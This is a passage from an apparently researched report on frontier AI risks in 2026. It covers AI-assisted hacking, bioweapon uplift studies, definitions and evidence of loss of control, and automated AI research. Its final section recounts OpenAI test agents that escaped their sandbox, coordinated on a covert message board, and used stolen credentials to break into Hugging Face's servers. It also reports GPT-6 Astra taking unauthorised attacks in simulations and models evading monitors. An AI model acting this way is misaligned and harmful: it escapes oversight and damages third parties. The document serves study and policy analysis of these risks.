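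The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in an earlier version. The comparison is rough because the two models searched different versions and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Even so, once Mozilla repairs a flaw, attackers cannot use it against Firefox users who install the update.

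Less advanced models can also help defenders. AISI reported that it ran several agents against a copy of its own systems, and that every model it tried found something worth fixing.

A fix protects people only once they have installed it. By May 2025, attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of their disclosure, according to the NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*. For example, a company that takes three days to install a fix is safe if attackers take five days to turn the newly announced flaw into a working attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for two days. AI can also help the company write and test fixes, but someone still has to check that a fix will not stop a hospital's equipment or a factory's machines. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours.

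Finding more flaws can make security worse for a while. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, worried in October 2025 that AI would reveal more weaknesses than organisations could sort through and fix. He expected a painful period, especially for those unable to use AI to defend themselves, before the country became better protected.

How much Project Glasswing helped depends partly on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June 2026 review by the independent research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 3 months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear. That is a little worrying, because an attacker needs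 a working exploit, while a defender can often repair a flaw without one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that recent models fit long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. It cites a software engineering test on which scores rose about as much as forecasters had predicted. Epoch AI's benchmarks are more relevant to Mythos Preview because they measure hacking directly.

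The head start was in any case short. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to match the model's hacking ability. About three weeks later, AISI found that GPT-5.5 came close, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5, and that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. In June, Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. A restricted release can give selected companies a few useful weeks, but a developer cannot control when others release models with similar abilities.

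Open-weight models limit the benefit further because attackers can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At advertised prices, a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. The cheapest model got less far, but that may matter little to an attacker with thousands of possible victims.

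If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models of similar ability would have appeared between August and November 2026, just as the attacks increased. This timing is at most suggestive of a link. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might take longer than usual to match so large a jump, and weaker models may be enough to exploit the simple weaknesses that most attackers target. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

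Defenders also cannot use agents as freely as attackers do. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes someone else's system, but a company that lets an agent change its own network could shut itself down. Chismon calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He suggests starting with low-risk actions, such as having an agent advise a person. The FBI wants organisations to go further and contain AI attacks automatically, while keeping human approval for payments.

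According to the NCSC, the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, which gives defenders one advantage for now. But defenders still need suitable tools and someone to look at the results. When AISI ran agents against the copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alert system did not flag any of their activity. Attackers could also design quieter frameworks.

In late 2026, attackers appear to have the advantage over organisations that neglect basic security. Most evidence from real attacks concerns weaknesses that those organisations could have fixed, and the NCSC says good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Large software makers are in a stronger position because they can use the best models to find flaws in their own code and send fixes to millions of users. The Zero Energy result makes this assessment less certain, because the models involved broke into a network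 with stronger controls and no known way in. AISI's planned ranges with active defenders should show whether a competent security team can still stop such models.

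## Help with biological and chemical weapons

AI's help with weapons is harder to study than its help with cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues point out that a realistic experiment might break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Its results could also help an attacker. Most of the evidence therefore comes from knowledge tests and experiments with harmless tasks.

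### What uplift measures

Uplift, the improvement that a model makes to people's results, depends on what the comparison group may use. Most studies let that group use the internet, so uplift is zero if people could have found the model's answer just as easily with a search engine. The trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. That comparison suits a company deciding whether to release a model, because it measures what the release would add. But a low result would not mean that Beam is harmless, since both models might help a great deal. The trial was also small, covered only written plans and produced no statistically significant result.

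Uplift also depends on who gets the help. Novices have more to learn from a model, but experts start much closer to a working weapon, so a little help may take them further. Researchers still disagree about which group AI helps more. They also distinguish knowledge, such as which steps to take and in what order, from the hands-on skill of carrying them out, which biologists often call tacit knowledge. A model can supply knowledge directly but can only coach someone in a skill, for example by suggesting what went wrong based on a photograph of a failed experiment.

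### Why a small study settles little

Suppose researchers give 40 novices a model and another 40 only the internet. Twelve people in the first group complete a task (30%), compared with eight in the second (20%). The model seems to have raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, or made success 1.5 times as likely.

The difference could easily be due to chance. If the model had no effect and everyone had a 25% chance of success, more than a third of such studies would still show a gap of at least four people in one direction or the other. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 9 percentage points worse with the model to 29 points better, so the model might slightly hinder people or might more than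 double their success rate.

With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 4 and 16 points, which would be good evidence of uplift. Researchers would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference of this kind, which is expensive if each person needs weeks in a laboratory. A "not significant" result in a small study therefore often means only that the researchers could not tell whether the model made a difference.

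### What models know and what novices get from them

According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in 2025 on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures in the experts' own specialties. The result alarmed many people because troubleshooting is supposed to take years of practice. But the researchers tested the model alone, so they did not measure how much it improves a person's ability to do the work.

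Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports later results on the same test. Experts averaged 22%, novices using models scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models, but models seem to perform much worse when a novice has to ask the questions and judge the answers.

The first uplift studies found little evidence that models help. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, non-significant improvement in accuracy over the internet alone, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. These studies were small and soon out of date. In 2025, Anthropic found that a model without safeguards helped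 substantially more than internet access alone on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (early 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the ratio is large partly because the baseline was low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study by Thinking A.I.des, puts accuracy at about 5% without a model and 17% with one, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. The study also had only 10 participants for the written tasks and 47 for those that needed programming. It is reasonable evidence that models help novices with biology on a computer, but it did not test laboratory work.

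### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, the novices worked in a laboratory without guidance on five harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but did not control the design.

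Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also reached that goal about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis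 after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help at most, and that a fivefold uplift was unlikely.

Researchers still disagree about why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the view that laboratory work is easier to learn by watching than by reading. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice was also to blame. For one task, the original analysis recorded 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

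Those 29 people may also have been more capable than the rest, so correct advice might not have helped everyone equally. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore show more uplift.

### What harmless tasks leave out

Researchers call these substitutes proxy tasks. For example, growing low-risk bacteria or making an ordinary medicine takes some of the same skills as making a weapon, without the danger. The laboratory trial left out several of the hardest parts of a real attempt. The researchers provided the building, equipment and supplies, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project or avoid attracting attention. Success in such a trial would not show that someone could produce or use a weapon.

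Proxy tasks can also understate the risk. The participants were paid volunteers, mostly undergraduates, who had four hours of training in using models and could not study outside their sessions. A determined person might spend years on the work or find an experienced partner.

Nobody has a reliable way to convert uplift on proxy tasks into a change in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is an informed guess, but it shows that they expected other obstacles to offset much of the effect. Chemical weapons are even harder to assess because developers and researchers have given them less attention than biological ones.

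### Precautions taken without proof

In 2025, several developers added safeguards, such as filters, because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make a weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as "high capability" models for the same reason. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning in its tests.

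These decisions were one response to the evidence dilemma. The companies could adjust a filter later but could not undo an attack. Filters also block legitimate scientists, because the methods used to study a disease can also be used to make it worse. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, it rewrote the rules so that the filters interrupted users about 85% less often, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

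The filters sometimes catch worrying requests. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic found between late 2025 and mid-2026. In one, a user connected to a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for work that would make a virus spread more easily. Claude refused, and the user tried to reach less restricted models. Anthropic did not name the scientists involved because some of them may have been doing legitimate research. The cases suggest that developers should worry about trained scientists as well as novices, although they do not prove that anyone was building a weapon.

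### Help for experts

Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In the system card for Mythos 5 (its report on testing the model), Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged two later versions, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, to be below CB-2.

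*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to complete difficult scientific projects with Mythos 5.2's help. One project involved viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of its 16 participants said that they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the less capable Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

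The exercise suggests that the model saves experts a lot of time, but the figures are people's estimates, not a comparison with a group that worked without it. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision not to declare CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted the company to say what score would have changed it. His criticism is fair because a company that has not set a limit in advance can explain away each small increase. MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, asked for new tests of expert-level help and for independent risk assessments.

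Models can also pass some of the manual work to machines. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software, and that one older OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA. Such robots might eventually make hands-on skill less important, but someone still has to obtain, supply and maintain them. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

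AI agents can operate both specialised biology software and robots. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can automate repeated rounds of designing and testing proteins, and that chat interfaces let people without expert training use some of the design software. The designs often don't work as intended, so someone still has to test them in a laboratory, but the process is much faster than designing by hand.

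A protein that works as intended could be a step towards a medicine, but it is not a weapon. There is also little research on how much more accessible chat interfaces make these tools, so it is unclear how much the interfaces add to the risk, or whether novices or experts would gain more.

### How much the practical barriers protect

Sceptics argue that a lack of information was never the main obstacle. An attacker has to obtain materials, make the agent, keep it stable, test it and release it, and a failure at any stage can end the attempt. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, calculates that an attempt with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has a less than 1% chance of succeeding. If AI made one step certain, the chance would only rise from about 0.8% to 1.6%.

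This calculation assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. Someone who could try each step three times would have an 87.5% chance of passing it and a 39% chance of passing all seven. Real attempts probably fall in between, because a person can repeat a failed experiment but may not be able to repeat a suspicious purchase. AI could help by explaining why the first attempt failed, and models do well in tests of this kind of troubleshooting.

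Critics also think the sceptics exaggerate how hard laboratory skills are to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a novice can learn basic techniques within weeks, and that the simplest route to misuse needs little more. They accept that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without models kept cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence.

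Another protection is that few people want to carry out such an attack, and those who do rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will weaken this protection by giving expertise to people who have only the motive, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. If enough people tried, the risk could be serious even if each had a very low chance of success.

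The practical barriers probably still stop most novices, but the evidence for this comes largely from models that are more than a year old. The barriers offer less protection against trained scientists, who already have many of the skills. Developers' filters are not enough on their own. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says that her team found open-weight models quite comparable to frontier models and could remove their safeguards easily and cheaply. Developers cannot recall those models. Guerra therefore wants obstacles at every stage, including having companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order. These checks work regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used.

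## Loss of control over an AI system

Loss of control over an AI system usually means a malfunction that people struggle to stop. It differs from misuse, such as using AI to hack a company or plan a weapon. Some writers apply the term to incidents such as an AI system deleting a database, while others reserve it for catastrophes, so people who agree on the facts may still disagree about the risk.

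### A narrow definition and a wide one

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition covers "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, but not the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually stop directing events themselves.

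The AI Kill Switch bill, a proposal in the US Congress, defines loss of control more broadly, and its definition may cover any case in which a model pursues a goal nobody intended. Campaigners also use the phrase loosely. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that companies had not been fully transparent about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" (ARI, 2026). The best-known incident of that summer, the July intrusion into Hugging Face, falls outside the narrow definition.

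Suppose an agent tidying a company's servers deletes the customer database. The data may be permanently lost, but this is not loss of control in the narrow sense, because the agent will still stop when someone tells it to. Under the wider definition, it is loss of control if the agent had learned to free up disk space regardless of the harm, since nobody intended that goal, but not if it was pursuing the right goal and mistook the database for old files. The company may not be able to tell from its records which of these happened.

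Another agent, told to speed up a website, starts breaking into a competitor's servers to use their computing power. An engineer cuts its connection four minutes later. Regaining control took almost no effort, so the narrow definition excludes this case as well. The wider definition probably includes it, because it depends on the agent's goal, regardless of how quickly the agent was stopped.

An agent that runs for days unnoticed is harder to classify. Nobody controls it in practice, but if a single command can stop it once someone notices, regaining control is easy. The narrow definition therefore excludes it, even though it may do far more damage than the agent caught within minutes. Under the wider definition, whether it counts again depends on its goal. A forgotten agent that keeps sending the weekly report its owner requested would not count.

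The narrow definition fits best when an agent has copies of itself elsewhere. If all the copies are on one cloud company's machines, the company can delete them within hours. If they are on unknown machines in several countries, deleting the copies that have been found achieves little, and people may have lost control permanently. It also matters who runs the copies, because a criminal with a stolen copy controls it even though its developer does not.

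The narrow definition suits a discussion of catastrophe but would make a poor legal trigger for a shutdown order, because by the time an AI system met it, the order would probably not work. The wider definition applies early enough for an order to help, but it also covers minor faults that an engineer could fix within hours.

### Capabilities, goals and oversight

The argument for taking the narrow kind seriously has three premises: AI models are capable of undermining human control, some of them act against their developers' intentions, and oversight fails to catch or stop them. The risk also depends on where a model is deployed. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent with access to cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

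The evidence on capabilities has changed most since February. Bengio and colleagues wrote then that for people to lose control of an AI system, it would have to work alone for long periods, hide what it was doing and keep running despite attempts to stop it. Agents at the time lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud servers, which they would need to do to copy themselves without help. In at least one laboratory study, however, researchers gave a model what they presented as its own code and weights, and it copied them to new servers. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, and two OpenAI models have taken over AISI's hardest simulated network.

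An AI system with the separate skills needed to escape might still be unable to do so, because it would have to combine them in the right order, over a long time, and against people trying to stop it. An escaped model would also need to keep renting or stealing expensive chips while people searched for it. This objection has weakened somewhat since February, but none of these tests shows a model surviving for long against determined defenders. AISI's network, for example, had no security team to evade.

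The second premise is about what models do with their capabilities. Developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn from training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This had worked perfectly in training, so nothing had revealed the mistake. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. A person could also deliberately give a system a harmful goal, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of human control.

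More capable models do not necessarily behave better. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model, when asked only to complete a cybersecurity test, took a range of attack actions that nobody had authorised. It did so more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Other models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing real was at risk. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such actions, so the results show what the model would attempt rather than what it could do to the public.

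Sceptics can reasonably object to treating every forbidden shortcut as an attempted escape, because taking a shortcut is very different from resisting human control. A model that breaks into a server to pass a test may stop when the test is over. However, a model could cause trouble without a lasting wish for freedom. Bengio and colleagues note that a misaligned system might resist being shut down just to continue pursuing its goal, whatever that goal was. It is unclear whether today's models would do this outside a laboratory.

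There is strong evidence that oversight can fail. According to ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), OpenAI learned about the July intrusion only when Hugging Face reported it, after OpenAI's agents had been coordinating for five days. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI concludes that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and that several of the properties that allow developers to monitor them are weakening.

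But one company's oversight failure does not prove that oversight cannot work. Some of the July failures were lapses in basic security that people know how to fix, and Hugging Face did notice the intruders. The premise is much stronger if AI work grows faster than people's ability to check it, which is the main concern in AISI's letter to the Prime Minister.

### A score for 13 models

All three premises must be true of the same AI system at the same time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure how close 13 models come to this. They could not wait for real cases because a loss of control may be irreversible by the time anyone can observe it.

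The researchers divided the risk into misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. They split these into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, hacking ability and deception, and tested the models on 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks. This gave each model three scores, which they multiplied together.

Multiplying the three scores gives different results from averaging them. If the scores ran from 0 to 1, a model with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would get 0.064 overall. So would a model with 0.4 for all three, although its average is lower. The method assumes that being easy to monitor largely offsets a model's motive and capability, which is plausible if someone acts on what the monitor finds.

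Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything by running the models through 400 simulated cases, made up of 20 versions each of 20 scenarios. The scenarios included models secretly pursuing a second objective and several models working together to get around a restriction. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it.

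The models' overall scores correlated with their average failure rates at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models. The score therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation in the models' average failure rates, but only about a third of the variation between individual results. It is much better for ranking models than for predicting how a model will behave in a particular situation.

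Capability alone did not explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to differences in how well the two models evaded monitoring. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen that reasoned before answering were more capable than versions that did not, but scored worse on motive. Extra training and monitoring aimed at a model's weaknesses reduced its failures with little loss of general performance.

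The correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 13 models, five of which are versions of Qwen. Even if all 13 were unrelated, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Some correlation was also likely from the start, because the researchers built the scenarios from the same aspects they used for the score. They designed the scenarios to bring out misbehaviour, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. GPT-4.1 was a weak monitor that only reviewed finished work, and a stronger one might have caught many of the failures. The finding about capability is probably the most useful, because it suggests that developers can make a model safer without making it less able.

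### The case that institutions can keep control

Some experts think that AI systems will never have the capabilities needed for a loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that does not depend on AI staying weak. Kapoor helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

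The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to spread. It distinguishes what an AI system can do from the power it has, which depends on what people let it control. It argues that a hospital or a power company will not give an important job to an AI system that has not proved reliable in less important ones, so a badly misaligned system should fail long before it is in a position to cause a catastrophe. Organisations can also use controls that engineers already understand, such as audits, fail-safes and narrow access rights. As AI takes over more tasks, supervising it becomes a larger part of people's work.

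Narayanan goes further in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He thinks people should assume, partly as a precaution, that every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on this being difficult. He also thinks many proposed safety measures make society more fragile because they focus on preventing a dangerous situation. He prefers resilience, the ability to withstand the problem when it comes. Companies already have to deal with malware that spreads by itself, and an escaped model might be a worse version of the same problem.

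This argument is strong for hospitals, banks and power companies, which answer to regulators and can refuse an unreliable product. It is weaker for AI developers, which use new models on their own systems months before anyone else sees them and have a strong commercial reason to give those models more work.

### The letter on automated AI research

AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is about this internal use. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the UK Prime Minister on 29 November 2026, and the government published the letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "no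 reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

They are concerned that developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI. In February, Claude did most of the work in less than 1% of Anthropic's research tasks, according to a summary of the letter by Inc. Russia (2026). By August, it did so in 26%, under human supervision. At OpenAI, the agents that each researcher directs do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays every day, up from half a workday at the start of the year. If AI systems eventually did all of this work, each could build a more capable successor without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

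Even partial automation can weaken oversight. When agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake that those systems miss may affect the next model. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 records, and people look at around 50 of them. If ten of the flagged records were serious and people picked 50 at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing at least one serious record. Anthropic presumably has software to pick out the most worrying records, in which case its oversight depends on how well that software works.

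These figures measure how much work agents do, not how much faster research has become. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, but with substantial uncertainty. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the redacted material could help other developers speed up, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

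De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that much of their data came from the developers' own estimates and that they did not know when progress would speed up or by how much. Shortages of chips and training data could slow progress, as could models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The government was less cautious. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham said that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

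The letter describes one industry in which AI has taken over a large share of important work within months, before anyone had shown that it was reliable enough. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI could improve quickly in the laboratory and still spread slowly through the economy. But a loss of control might also begin in that industry, because its AI agents work near the weights and computing power that an escaping model would need.

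More data may not settle the disagreement in time. *Underdetermination at the frontier*, by elsiejang1, quotes researchers at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who concluded that it would be difficult to tell in advance whether automated research would lead to extremely capable AI or level off. Similarly, Fist, Khan and colleagues think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but much less on how far it would speed up AI development or whether it would cause severe harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they still favour some preparation, provided little would be lost if the danger turns out to be small.

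In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They saw a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

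## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' records, so outsiders know an unusual amount about what went wrong.

### The test and the agents

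The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it learns little about a model's ability if the model refuses to try. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

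According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, an internal research model drove most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. A few agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove confidential details. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. They could not rule out that it had misled them, since that model had taken part in the attack.

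### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came during training, weeks before the intrusion. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents on a shared internal service that supplied software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. On 26 May, agents got past their isolation and reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

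On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents continued to send heavy traffic, which took the service down late on 4 July.

The next day, responders discovered that agents had obtained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the route the agents had used. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06.

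### The intrusion

By the evening of 8 July, the agents had a new message board. About 1,200 of them used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and a few agents handed out jobs to many others.

On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and it posted them on the board. The main intrusion began early on Saturday 11 July, when agents got data out of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. That afternoon they ran their own commands on one of the servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. In all, they ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private collections of code, and took credentials for databases and the company's internal messaging system.

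Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and is quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, noted that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

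The agents also got into four accounts on four other online services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but do not know what it was.

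### Hugging Face's response and the models that refused to help

Hugging Face uses AI models to sort through its security alerts, and this system flagged the break-in. Staff repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the case to law enforcement. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. It also said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

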